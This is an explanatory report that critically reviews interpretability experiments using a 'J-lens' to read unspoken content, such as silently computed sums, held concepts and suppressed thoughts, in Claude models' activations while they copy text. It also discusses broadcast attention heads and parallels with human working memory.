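average of ((s − m)/σ)⁴ − 3

which comes to 0 for a bell curve. Suppose that a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens whose scores follow a bell curve, and then one token's score moves to 20 standard deviations above the mean. The excess kurtosis goes from 0 to about 14.6. A value near zero therefore suggests a list with no clear winners, and a high value suggests that the lens has picked out a few words. In Sonnet 4.5 it stays near zero for the first third of the network, rises, and then falls in the last few layers.

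Persistence across positions is the measurement most relevant to holding something. The researchers checked how often the top word at one token is also the top word a little further on, and compared this with the rate after shuffling the positions. The two rates hardly differ in the early layers. Persistence rises sharply at about the same depth as the other measures, peaks in the middle layers, and falls near the top, where the model has to represent a new prediction for each token. This shows that the middle layers tend to carry content from one token to the next. But the topic of ordinary text also persists, so this measurement doesn't show how long a seven stays at the top while the model copies.

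The upper boundary is a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues say they located it by looking at the statistics and have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. The predicted next token sometimes appears within the middle range too. They add that transitions are more gradual in some models than in Sonnet 4.5, and that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

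#### Is the early silence in the model or in the lens?

All of these statistics come from the J-lens, so the lower boundary would look the same whether the lens fails in early layers or the model has nothing there for it to detect. Gurnee and colleagues ran one experiment that partly avoids this problem.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. If e_A and e_B are the input vectors for the two names, the blend is

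(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where α runs from 0 (all B) to 1 (all A). They then measured where the activation h at that token lay on the line between the activations for the pure names, h_B and h_A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share, calculated without the lens, is 0 for B and 1 for A. Across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, it changed smoothly with the blend in early layers. From about depth 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold, as though the model had selected one country.

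This is decent evidence that something changes in Sonnet 4.5 about a third of the way up, but weaker evidence that held content starts there. The transition was already sharpening from about depth 21, so 38 is closer to the end of a gradual change than to a sudden one. The experiment also concerns a word in the input, which is present from the first layer, whereas a seven at "ook" has to come from elsewhere. And when the input was an unblended country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers, so even this lens can detect some content in the early layers.

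Some evidence also suggests that the lens limits what can be read in the early layers. Its vectors there all lie close to a small subspace of the residual stream, so the vectors for thousands of different words can differ in only a few directions, and the lens can't separate the words well, whatever the model represents. The R-lens found readable content in much earlier layers of some open models, which supports this explanation.

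The lower boundary is probably the depth at which the J-lens becomes reliable on this model. In the copying task, "arithmetic" appears near the bottom of the readable range, so it may have started below that range. The order of "nine" and "seven" is more certain because both appear where the lens works.

### How often the held content appears

One token in one sentence can't show how reliable the effect is. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran many trials of three kinds of task: thinking of a member of a category, evaluating an expression, and counting the width of a line. Each had versions with an instruction to think about the target and versions with no instruction. (They also tried telling the model to ignore the target, which lowered the rate but not to zero.)

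For categories and expressions, a trial counts as positive if the target is the lens's top word at any layer and any position. Without an instruction, the rate is about zero. With one, the target appears on what the researchers call "a substantial fraction of trials", and the rate tends to increase from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. In a related experiment with a looser rule, where the sum was the model's only extra task, the answer to the sum was among the lens's top five words somewhere in the response on 95% of trials.

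Counting a hit anywhere is generous. The painting sentence has about ten tokens, and with 25 layers that makes 250 chances per trial. Suppose that "seven" came top by accident in one reading out of every thousand, and that readings were independent. Then

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

so 22% of trials would count as positive with no arithmetic in the model at all.

The baseline removes most of this worry. Trials without an instruction get the same 250 chances and almost never produce a hit, so the many chances alone can't explain the positive trials. Even if the baseline were as high as 1%, only about one reading in 25,000 would be an accidental hit.

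The baseline doesn't rule out an effect of the words in the prompt, since merely mentioning the target raises the rate almost as much as an instruction does. For citrus fruits, this makes it hard to say that the model is following the instruction. It is less of a problem for sums, provided that the prompt mentions the expression and not its value, because the model would still have to work out the value.

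A more basic limitation is that the rule detects whether a target appears but doesn't measure how long it persists. A trial in which "seven" appears at one layer of one token scores the same as a trial in which it stays on top from "The" to "wall", so the score alone can't show that the model kept a value in mind while it wrote. Other readouts suggest that the content comes and goes. When the researchers asked for two concepts at once, both appeared at "ook" and neither appeared two tokens later at "on".

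The rule also ignores depth, so a hit in the unreliable early layers counts as much as one in the middle range. It checks for a single target, which for an expression is presumably its value. The aggregate rates therefore measure how often an answer like the seven appears, but not how often an intermediate value like the nine appears before it. The evidence for intermediate steps during copying comes mostly from the worked example.

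The rule is otherwise strict. If "seven" ranked second to "answer" at every layer, the trial would count as a miss. The same would happen if the model represented seven in some form other than the J-lens vector for that word. This may be a problem for numbers in particular, because in a separate test with countries, months, animals and number words, the number words were the most weakly present in the J-lens. A trial may fail because the lens misses the number, because the model gets the arithmetic wrong, or because it doesn't do both tasks at once, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

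Gurnee and colleagues score the line-width task differently, using what they call precision. Among the readings where the top word is a number, precision is the fraction where that number equals the true width. For example, if the true width were 40 and the top numbers at five readings were 40, 41, 40, 39 and 40, precision would be 60%, although every reading was within one character of the truth. A model whose top word was a number at only one reading would score 100% if that number was correct. Precision can't be compared with the rates for the other two tasks, and it depends heavily on phrasing, ranging from 14% to 56% on Opus 4.5.

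The evidence for an increase with model size comes from three models from one company, which probably differ in training as well as size. The researchers sample 25 layers from each model, so the larger ones don't get more chances to score. Larger models may be better at silent arithmetic, more inclined to follow a side instruction, or easier to read with the J-lens.

### Has anyone repeated the copying task?

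A brief search found no replication of the copying task on an open model or a newer Claude, so the readouts of 3² − 2, the citrus fruits and the silent count all come from one team using its own lens on its own models. Outsiders can't check these readouts directly because they don't have access to Claude's activations.

Other parts of the work have had independent checks. A commentary that Anthropic invited from Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The introduction to the commentaries doesn't list which findings were replicated. The failed replication on GPT-2 has little bearing on copying, since GPT-2 predates the training that makes models follow instructions.

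*J-Space* may contain the closest published readout on an open model, though it describes the copying results and runs a different prompt. It applies a J-lens to Gemma-3-4b on the prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, and at layer 25 the list shifted to "legs" and "claws". The unspoken intermediate thus appeared before the material for the answer, as nine comes before seven. It did so roughly 62 to 71 percent of the way through the model, well within the middle range found in Sonnet 4.5. But the model was about to continue with a fact about spiders, so it wasn't holding something unrelated to the surface text.

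The experiment is not technically hard to repeat. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and the prompts from their main experiments, and *jspace lenses* offers ready-made lenses for five open models, including two instruction-following versions of Gemma 4. A useful repetition would need a model that copies the sentence without errors, and sums with different answers. It should also report the rank of the answer and of each intermediate value at every copied token, to show whether each value appears and how long it stays readable.

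## How far instructions control what is held

A prompt that asks a model to concentrate on citrus fruits also mentions them, so "orange" at "ook" could come from the request or just from the mention. To tell these apart, researchers compare prompts that mention the same thing but give different instructions about it.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

Jack Lindsey, who later supervised the J-lens project at Anthropic, ran an earlier version of the copying experiment without the lens. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison prompt, he asked them not to think about that word.

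To measure how strongly a model represented the word, Lindsey first built a concept vector v for it from requests to talk about the word, as Gurnee and colleagues later did. The strength at each token of the copied sentence is then the cosine similarity between the activation h and v:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The same calculation with vectors for unrelated words gives a baseline.

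About two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's network, the instruction to think about aquariums produced a strong "aquariums" signal on some tokens of the sentence. The instruction not to think about them produced a weaker signal that was still slightly above zero. Lindsey found the same difference on average across 16 randomly chosen examples, though the examples varied considerably. The signal often spiked at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern.

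*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* covers nine production models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. All nine represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the final layer, where it could affect the output. In more recent models, such as Opus 4.1, it had returned to the baseline by then.

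A signal above the baseline isn't in itself evidence of control. The baseline words don't appear in the prompt, so the signal for "aquariums" could exceed theirs just because the prompt mentions aquariums. The gap between the two instructions is better evidence because both contain the word.

But the gap might just reflect a tendency to represent a word less strongly when there is a "don't" or a "no" nearby. Lindsey tested this on Opus 4.1 with prompts that contain the word in a positive or negative phrase but don't ask the model to think about it. One says that the thing the word names does or doesn't exist. In two others, the user says they often, or don't often, think about it. A fourth promises the model a reward or a punishment if the *user* thinks about the word while the model writes. The gaps in these cases were much smaller or absent. When the prompt instead promised a reward if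 the *model* thought about the word, the results were very similar to those from a direct instruction. So the effect seems to depend on who is supposed to do the thinking, which is hard to explain by negative words alone.

The gap was typically larger in the earlier and less capable models. So although Gurnee and colleagues found that held content appears more often in larger models, larger models don't necessarily control it better. Lindsey also cautions that the Claude models differ in too many ways to attribute such differences to any one cause.

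### Control without naming the target

According to Lindsey's summary, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested control by choosing a probe direction in advance and giving the model labelled examples in the prompt. From these examples, the model could learn to report how far its activations extended along that direction and to shift them along it.

The model learns the target from examples here, so the effect of simply naming a concept is less of a worry. However, Lindsey objects that the prompt in effect asks the model to write text similar in meaning to the positive examples, so the shift may be a by-product of preparing to write such text. Replacing the model's response with fixed text doesn't remove the problem, because the model may still have been preparing to write something other than that text.

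Lindsey acknowledges a similar limitation in the aquarium experiment. The concept vector comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about aquariums, so a high cosine could partly reflect a readiness to mention them. The prompt should reduce this problem, since it makes clear that the model needn't write anything about aquariums.

### Mentioning something compared with asking for it

Gurnee and colleagues separate mentioning the target from asking the model to think about it more directly, by comparing four kinds of prompt. A *focus* prompt asks the model to concentrate on the target. A *mention* prompt names the target without asking the model to do anything with it. An *ignore* prompt says the target is irrelevant to the task, and a *don't think* prompt tells the model not to think about it ("whatever you do, do not think about X"). Each kind has five to eight phrasings. For categories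 and sums, a trial again counts as positive if there is at least one hit anywhere in the copied sentence.

Mentioning a value was enough for the models to represent it on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. An instruction not to think about the value left the rate roughly the same as mentioning it. An instruction to ignore it lowered the rate well below that level on all three models, though not to zero.

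Gurnee and colleagues compare this imperfect suppression to the "white bear" effect in people, where trying to suppress a thought makes it more frequent than it would be with no instruction. The parallel is loose, because a prompt has to name a thought to forbid it, and naming it already accounts for the increase. Forbidding the thought appears to make it neither more nor less frequent than merely mentioning it does.

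The small difference between "focus" and "don't think" seems to conflict with Lindsey's results, where every model showed a gap. The different scoring rules may explain much of this. In a hypothetical case, a target might rank first in the lens at six of a sentence's ten tokens after "concentrate on" and at one of the ten after "do not think about". An average over tokens, like Lindsey's, would show a large gap, but a rule that requires only one hit would count both trials as positive. The one-hit rule also leaves "focus" little room to improve on "mention" if "mention" already succeeds on most trials. The comparison therefore shows that a hit is weak evidence that the model followed an instruction, but "focus" might still make the target stronger or keep it present for longer.

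The ignore prompts are better evidence of control, because the model represents the target less often even though the prompt mentions it. But the model may not be suppressing the target. If the prompt calls citrus fruits irrelevant, attention heads may retrieve less information about them, as they would for any other irrelevant text. "Do not think about citrus fruits" instead makes them the subject of an instruction that applies throughout the copying. If this explanation is right, relevance affects what the model holds more than commands do.

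These experiments support the claim that a prompt's wording can raise or lower how strongly a model represents a concept while copying, and that the meaning of the wording matters. They don't establish deliberate control in the ordinary sense, in which someone can bring a thought to mind and then dismiss it. The models often represent a concept that nobody asked them to think about, and telling them not to think about it does little to remove it.

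#### What the arithmetic prompt mentions

In the arithmetic task, it is unclear what a mention prompt contains. Gurnee and colleagues write that it "simply names the target", which could mean the expression, 3² − 2, or its value, seven.

If the prompt contains the expression, the model works out the value without being asked, much as a person who sees 2 + 2 may think of four. The seven at "ook" would still come from a calculation, but it would not show that the instruction caused it. If the prompt contains the value, the seven is an effect of priming, and the mention trials provide no evidence about arithmetic.

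The mention prompts seem more likely to contain the expression than its value. A focus prompt has to contain the expression, since the task is to evaluate it. If the mention prompts contained the value, they would reveal the answer that the model has to work out in the focus prompts, and comparing the two would make little sense. This is an inference from the design, and checking the individual prompt templates would settle it. Running both versions would also be useful. If a seven appeared as often after "3² − 2" as after "7", that would suggest that the model silently evaluates simple sums almost automatically.

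Either way, the high rate for mention makes the focus trials harder to interpret. The worked example, with nine followed by seven, is still evidence that the model represents the steps of a calculation, but it isn't good evidence that the model does so because it was told to.

#### Different wordings of the same instruction

The line-width task behaves differently from the other two in all four conditions. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it is harder to do and to specify. The model has to keep a running count of characters, and the wording of the focus instructions varies from counting the characters to figuring out the column number.

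On Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14% to 56% across instructions with the same purpose. A researcher who had tried only one of them might have concluded either that the model can silently measure a line quite well or that it mostly can't.

The same caution applies to the other results. Lindsey used only one or a few prompt templates for each experiment and warns that the choice of template probably matters. For categories and sums, "ignore" and "don't think" both ask the model to leave something out, so the difference between them is one of wording.

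### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction might change a model's whole representation of a text or only add a label to it. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model some JavaScript with the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python." If the model represented the code as though it were Python, the word "python" in the lens would be one sign of a much broader change.

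The experiments covered four properties, with 24 stimuli each. Besides the programming language, the model had to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. The experiments also included matched stimuli that really had each property, such as actual Python code.

They took two measurements at the tokens of the stimulus. The first was how strongly the J-lens showed the name of the property. The second was a probe for the property itself, with its J-space component removed. To build the probe, they took the average activation on stimuli with the property, μ₊, and subtracted the average on stimuli without it, μ₋:

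p = μ₊ − μ₋

They then used gradient pursuit to find the 25 J-lens vectors that best account for p, and projected them out of p to get p_rest. They scored each activation h as p_rest · h. The score measures how much the activation resembles one for a real example of the property, leaving out the part that can be read as words through the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues express both measurements in standard deviations from a baseline with no instruction to imagine. The instruction typically raised the measurement for the property's name by several standard deviations, while the probe's reading stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline for every property. Real examples moved the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations.

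In the opposite case, a sentence actually in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" still ranked far down in the lens. So the model can represent a sentence as past tense without "past" appearing in the lens. It can also represent the label without treating the sentence as past tense.

This is fairly good evidence that the instruction adds a label and mostly doesn't change how the model reads the text. But the probe can only detect changes that resemble a real example, so the instruction could still change something outside the J-space. For example, a model might represent "code I am imagining to be Python" along a different direction, which a probe built from real Python would miss. The instruction also contains the word "Python", and bare mentions work well in the copying task, so a passing reference to Python might have raised the name just as much.

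The result also affects how we should interpret the aquarium experiment. Concept vectors of the kind Lindsey used lie mostly outside the J-space. Their J-space component usually accounts for 6 to 7% of the squared length, which is about a quarter of the length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). If the instruction to think about aquariums changed the activation only along this component, the dot product with the full concept vector would still rise, by about a quarter as much as it would for an equally large change along the whole vector. The rise that Lindsey measured could therefore come from a change in the J-space alone, and it doesn't show whether anything else changed.

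This suggests that the model may represent a held seven differently from a "7" on the page. A probe trained on written numbers could miss the held seven even when the J-lens shows it clearly.

### Asking for the label

All the instructions so far name what the model should or shouldn't hold. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test in which the prompt doesn't name it. They gave the model one of two questions followed by the same short passage, and looked for a property's label among the lens's top ten words at each token of the passage. One question asked for the next word, which the model can't predict well without being sensitive to the property. The other asked the model to name the property.

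In one example, the passage leads up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked for that word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and adjective-related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. In a second example, "past" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about the time of the events.

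Gurnee and colleagues give four more examples, involving British and American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. The label appeared in the lens at few or no positions with the next-word question and at several with the naming question. The next-word predictions still fitted the property every time, such as "colour" after a passage with British spelling, so the model must have had the information under both questions. The silent count of line width followed the same pattern, with number words appearing only when the task called for a number.

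Mention alone is a weaker explanation here, because the question "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" doesn't contain the word "adjective". The question could still lead the model to represent grammatical terms in general, so it would help to know whether "noun" and "verb" appeared too. The few examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

The naming question also differs from the copying task because the model is going to write "adjective" in its answer. The label at earlier tokens may therefore be an early version of that answer, rather than something the model holds without ever needing to write it. The paired questions show that the model's task affects which information it puts into words internally, but they are weaker evidence that a model can hold an arbitrary thought on request.

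### Trying not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at what else appears when a model fails to suppress a thought. They asked the model to copy the sentence about the painting without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested both a post-trained model, which has been trained to act as an assistant, and the base model from before that training.

The bridge appeared in both models' lenses, as "Golden" in the base model and "bridge" in the post-trained one. The base model's lens otherwise showed general words such as "thinking" and "thoughts". The post-trained model's lens also showed "damn".

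They repeated the test with 40 concepts, of which 30 were famous named entities and 10 were common nouns, and added a matching instruction to think about each one. The concept reached the lens's top five at some copied token on nearly every trial, whichever instruction the prompt contained. The words that might express a reaction to failure depended much more on the instruction:

| Model and instruction | A word beginning with "fail" | "damn" |
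|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, don't think | 93% of trials | 82% |
| Base, don't think | 17% | 30% |
| Either model, think | 0% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the words are a trace of the post-trained model appraising its own thinking. They also point out that the words might be a response to the instruction and not to the failure, so the words don't establish that the model notices its failure and is annoyed by it.

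The data can't easily separate these explanations, because suppression almost never succeeded with these prompts. To show that "damn" is a response to failure, we would need to find that it is rarer on trials with the same instruction where the concept doesn't appear in the lens. Researchers could also remove the concept from the activations while the model copies and check whether "damn" disappears.

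Being told not to think of something is also a familiar game, and people who write about it often describe losing. A model could learn to associate the instruction with failure from such text alone. The base model's lower but nonzero rates fit this explanation, but it doesn't account for why post-training makes the words so much more common.

#### Why a forbidden concept might have to be present

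Another experiment suggests why "don't think" might work so badly. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They asked the model to name either the implied country or one that the sentence does *not* describe. The model did both tasks reliably on the 63 items.

They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept between depths 38 and 54. The model could still name the concept about as well as before, but it failed roughly five times as often when told to avoid it. An equally large change to another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. Removing the vector between depths 75 and 92 instead made the model less likely to say the concept, whether it was told to name it or avoid it.

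So the model seems to use an early representation of France to avoid saying "France", and a later one to say it. If something similar happens during copying, a model instructed not to think about a concept would need to represent it in order to keep it out of the text. But the experiment only tests avoiding a word in the output, and a model that copies the painting sentence correctly doesn't need to avoid writing "bridge".

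## How a held value reaches the copied words

The first section described three ways a seven could reach "ook". In the *stored-value account*, the model does the sum while reading the instruction, and attention heads at each copied token retrieve the result. In the *recomputation account*, those heads retrieve the problem, and the layers at each copied token solve it again. In the *chain account*, each copied token gets the value from the previous one, so only the first has to get it from the instruction.

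In all three accounts, the model represents seven at the token "ook". The accounts differ on how deep in the model this representation can appear, what happens at neighbouring tokens, and which attention it depends on.

### What each account predicts

An attention head can't read anything computed in later layers. Under the stored-value account, a representation of seven can therefore appear at a copied token only in layers after the one where it first formed in the instruction. If we stopped the copied tokens from attending to the instruction in those later layers, the representation would disappear from the copied tokens.

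Recomputation predicts something different because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a certain layer turns "three squared" into nine when the model answers an ordinary arithmetic problem, the same layer can do so at "ook". Nine and seven should therefore appear at "ook" at roughly the same layers as in an ordinary problem, provided that the 3, the square and the 2 reach that position early enough. After that, cutting the copied tokens off from the instruction should make no difference.

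The depths that these two accounts predict could differ by as little as one layer, which is too small a gap to see in readouts from 25 sampled layers. But if the seven appeared at "ook" at a lower depth than at any earlier position, the model must have computed it there rather than fetched it.

Under the chain account, a value can move across only a limited number of tokens, because each step from one token to the next uses at least one layer. Suppose a network has 60 layers and the seven is present after layer 30 at the first copied token. A head in layer 31 can carry it to the second token, a head in layer 32 can carry it to the third, and after 30 steps no layers are left. The painting sentence has only about ten tokens, so a chain could reach its end, but the seven would first appear in a later layer at each successive token. Such a chain could not carry a value through a long paragraph.

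A chain also breaks if one token lacks the value. An attention head could skip that token and read the value from an earlier copied token, but it would then be fetching a stored value rather than continuing the chain.

| | Stored value | Recomputation | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at the instruction | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Nine at a copied token | Possible | Expected | Possible |
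| Effect of a token without the seven | None on later tokens | None on later tokens | Later tokens lose it |
| Attention that the seven depends on | To the instruction, after the sum is finished | To the instruction, before the sum starts | To the preceding copied token |

### What the readouts rule out

In the readout at "ook", nine appears before seven, as recomputation predicts. The stored-value account can produce the same order only if the heads also fetch a nine that the model no longer needs, as the first section explained, so the order slightly favours recomputation.

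Not finding the 3 and the 2 at "ook" would be little evidence against the model recomputing the sum there, as an example of plain arithmetic suggests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces how Sonnet 4.5 completes "(4+17)*2+7=", using a graph of which lens concepts feed into which. The 21 appeared in the graph already computed. Swapping the lens coordinates of the 4 or the 17 for those of another number had essentially no effect on the answer, and the 2 never appeared as a separate concept. The model evidently used these numbers, but mostly in a form that the lens doesn't show.

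Held values appear at some tokens and not others, which is a problem for the chain account. When the model had to hold two concepts, both appeared at "ook" and neither at "on", two tokens later. When it had to hold citrus fruits and evaluate 3² − 2, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". In a pure chain, the answer would have had to pass through "ook" and "edly" to reach "on".

The displayed readouts don't fully rule out that the answer was present at "ook". They come from a single depth, 75, so the answer might have been present at an earlier layer and removed before that depth. It might also have been there in a form that the lens can't read. Work by Bogdan and Lindsey, which Gurnee and colleagues cite, gives reason to take this second possibility seriously. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can represent the same name or trait in different formats, or "slots", depending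 on whether the text is currently discussing the entity or discussed it earlier. For example, if a story describes Anna as a doctor and then turns to Ben, the model may still represent that Anna is a doctor, but in the slot for earlier entities. When asked an explicit question about such information, the model could use only the current-entity slot.

The model could similarly represent the seven at "ook" in a format for things that aren't currently in use, then return it to a readable format at "on". There is no direct evidence that this happens in the painting sentence, but the possibility means that an empty readout doesn't establish that a token lacks the value.

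In ordinary text, the lens's top word in the middle layers often stays the same from one token to the next. This could come from a chain, in which each token passes the word to the next, or from each token retrieving the word separately from the same source. For example, if ten tokens all retrieve "orange" from the instruction, "orange" will persist across all ten without any of them passing it on.

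#### Can a model finish the work while reading?

If the stored-value account is right, the model must reach a result before it starts to write. Post-trained models do this in at least some cases. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model seven prompts that asked it to think of an item from a category without revealing it yet. While the post-trained model was reading the user's message, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the lens output. This was typically not the case in the base model.

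Something similar happens even before the user has asked for anything. When a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone". The base model's lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" there.

These examples make it plausible that the model already represents the seven at the end of the instruction, but they don't show it, because choosing an animal or recognising an overdose isn't arithmetic. A simple check would be to apply the lens to the instruction itself in the copying prompt and see whether the seven appears there, and at what depth.

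An experiment described in a later section also provides evidence that a model can fetch content that exists only in its activations. Researchers add a concept's lens vector to the activations on the user's message, and the model can often name the concept afterwards. The text never mentions the concept, so the model can't recompute it from the text and must get it from the altered activations, directly or through intermediate positions.

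So the chain account probably fails as a full explanation, but the stored-value and recomputation accounts both remain possible. Mixtures are possible too, such as fetching a stored nine and doing the subtraction at "ook". Gurnee and colleagues say that whether the same information enters the J-space depends on the task, which suggests some kind of selection, but that they haven't identified the mechanism.

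### The heads that relay lens content

Gurnee and colleagues identified a group of attention heads that seem to specialise in moving J-space content between tokens. They call these *broadcast heads* and select them using only the model's weights.

The information a head carries depends on the product of its two fixed matrices, W_OV = W_O W_V. If an earlier position contains a direction v, the head writes W_OV v at the current position, scaled by the attention weight. A head that relays J-lens vectors well should write them strongly without turning one word's vector into another's, so the researchers measure both properties.

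A head's *gain* is the average length of W_OV v over all J-lens vectors v, each scaled to length 1, divided by the same average for random directions. A gain of 3 means that the head's output is, on average, three times as long for lens vectors as for random ones.

*Label preservation* measures whether the lens vector for a word such as "seven" still matches "seven" best after the head has moved it. For each lens vector v_i, the researchers compute W_OV v_i and rank all the lens vectors by their cosine similarity to it. The score is the reciprocal of v_i's own rank, so ranking third scores 1/3. They average these scores and compare the result with the same statistic for random directions, so that a head that copies all directions equally well gets no credit.

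They then rank the heads in the workspace layers on each measure and score each head by the worse of its two ranks. A head that ranks 2nd on gain and 40th on label preservation therefore scores 40, which is worse than the 12 scored by a head that ranks 10th and 12th. The 1% of heads with the best scores are the broadcast heads.

Any ranking puts some heads at the top, so the researchers repeated the selection for other sets of directions. One set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them but changes their directions in the residual stream. Others came from the output weights of MLP neurons and from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned features. The heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any comparison set. Among the autoencoder features, those most closely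 aligned with the J-space had the best relays.

#### Removing them

Gurnee and colleagues set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero at every token to see what these heads do in a running model. As controls, they did the same to five random sets of heads, matched to the broadcast heads in number and layer.

On ordinary documents, removing the broadcast heads changed the lens's top 25 words at each position more than removing the control heads did. At the most affected layers, 67% of those words stayed in the top 25 without the broadcast heads, compared with 86% without the control heads. Removing the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the control heads.

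The effect on reports was much larger. The rate at which the model named an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, whereas removing control heads left it intact or slightly higher. Removing the broadcast heads also produced about a third of the drop in experiential language that the researchers saw when they removed the model's strongest J-space content directly. ("Experiential language" here means describing thoughts and feelings as though from the inside.)

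This is good evidence that a small set of heads carries J-space content and that some tasks depend on it, but it is weaker evidence about copying. Two thirds of the lens words remained even at the most affected layers, so most of what the lens shows at a token comes from other heads or from the layers at that token. The researchers also don't report removing the heads while the model copies text and holds a sum.

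The existence of these heads also does not favour one account over another. The selection uses only W_OV, which determines what a head carries, and ignores the query and key weights, which determine where it reads from. A head that copies "seven" faithfully could fetch it from the instruction or from the preceding copied token, and we need to know which to choose between the accounts. In a separate analysis of the weights, J-space directions matched the value and output weights of attention heads far more strongly than other directions did. Their match with the query and key weights was weaker, though still above the level for random directions. The J-space therefore seems to serve mainly as content that attention moves, and to play a somewhat smaller part in determining where attention goes.

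The broadcast heads are concentrated in the first half of the workspace layers, at depths of roughly 38 to 65. When Opus 4.5 answered a longer sum, the first intermediate value didn't reach the top of the lens until about depth 71, which would be too late for most of these heads to fetch it. If the result of 3² − 2 appears at a similar depth, the broadcast heads are better placed to fetch the problem than the result. But 3² − 2 is a much easier sum, the two depth measurements come from different models, and heads outside the top 1% can carry numbers too.

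### How the task itself can travel

Recomputing the value at a copied token requires the operations as well as the numbers, and the lens does show "arithmetic" at "ook". Research on learning from examples shows how attention can carry information about a task separately from its content.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), gave models a few worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. They took the activation at the point where the next answer was due and inserted it into a run without the examples. The model then performed the task on a new input. Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), built a similar vector from the average outputs of a few attention heads. Adding it to the residual stream in an unrelated context could make the model produce, for example, a word's opposite.

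The vectors are what this report calls task representations. They affect what the model does but don't contain a particular answer. For example, a vector for "give the capital" has to combine with "France" before the model can produce "Paris".

Later findings link function and task vectors more closely to the lens readouts. According to Gurnee and colleagues, other researchers have found that these vectors can be read as vocabulary words, and that a few heads transport them at depths similar to those of the broadcast heads. So the word "arithmetic" at "ook" might be the readable part of a vector that affects what later layers compute, or it might equally be a label with no effect on them. The parallel also isn't exact, because the copying prompt gives an instruction instead of worked examples.

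A single vector can apparently combine an operation with one of its numbers. In the graph of "(4+17)*2+7=", the model represented "doubled" rather than "times" and "2" separately. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. A copied token might likewise receive "minus two" as one item. The J-lens would have trouble showing this, because no single token means "minus two" or "plus seven".

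This makes recomputation simpler, because the heads at "ook" might need only "three squared" and "minus two". They wouldn't have to fetch every symbol in the expression and put them in the right order.

### Retrieval and human working memory

The usual picture of human working memory resembles the chain account. Neurons that represent an item keep firing after the item disappears, and loops between brain areas sustain the activity. If the activity stops, the memory is lost.

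*Activity-silent* theories propose something closer to the stored-value account. On these theories, an item can leave a temporary change in the connections between neurons, which then fall quiet until a cue reactivates it. Gurnee and colleagues mention a known mathematical relationship between this kind of memory and attention. It is easiest to see without the softmax that attention normally applies to its weights. Let k_j and v_j be the key and value vectors that a head computes at position j, and q its query at the current position. Then

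Σ_j (k_j · q) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

On the left, the head compares its query with every earlier key and mixes the values according to how well the keys match. On the right, each earlier item has added v_j k_jᵀ to one matrix of connection strengths, and the query is the cue used to read from it. The two sides are equal, so this simplified attention is a memory stored in connection strengths.

The equality doesn't hold with softmax, so a real transformer has to keep each position's key and value separately, and its memory grows with the text. In a single matrix of fixed size, new items eventually interfere with old ones, which seems much closer to how human memory works.

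Because attention can retrieve earlier states, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the workspace at each token, which has limited capacity, from access to earlier tokens, which isn't limited in this way. They also expect a model's workspace contents to change more abruptly from token to token than a person's thoughts do from moment to moment. The gaps in the copying readouts fit this expectation well.

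Neither theory of human memory has a close counterpart to recomputation, which is more like looking at a sum on paper and solving it again before writing each word.

#### Two neuroscientists' view

Anthropic invited comments on this work from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a brain-wide network makes it available to many specialised processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, they describe the near absence of self-sustaining activity in Claude as a key difference from the brain. Recurrent loops keep the contents of the brain's workspace active, whereas a transformer only reacts to its input.

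They mention two things that may reduce the difference. A model's layers run in order, so depth could play the role that time plays in the brain. The model also reads its own output as it writes, which creates a loop from one token to the next.

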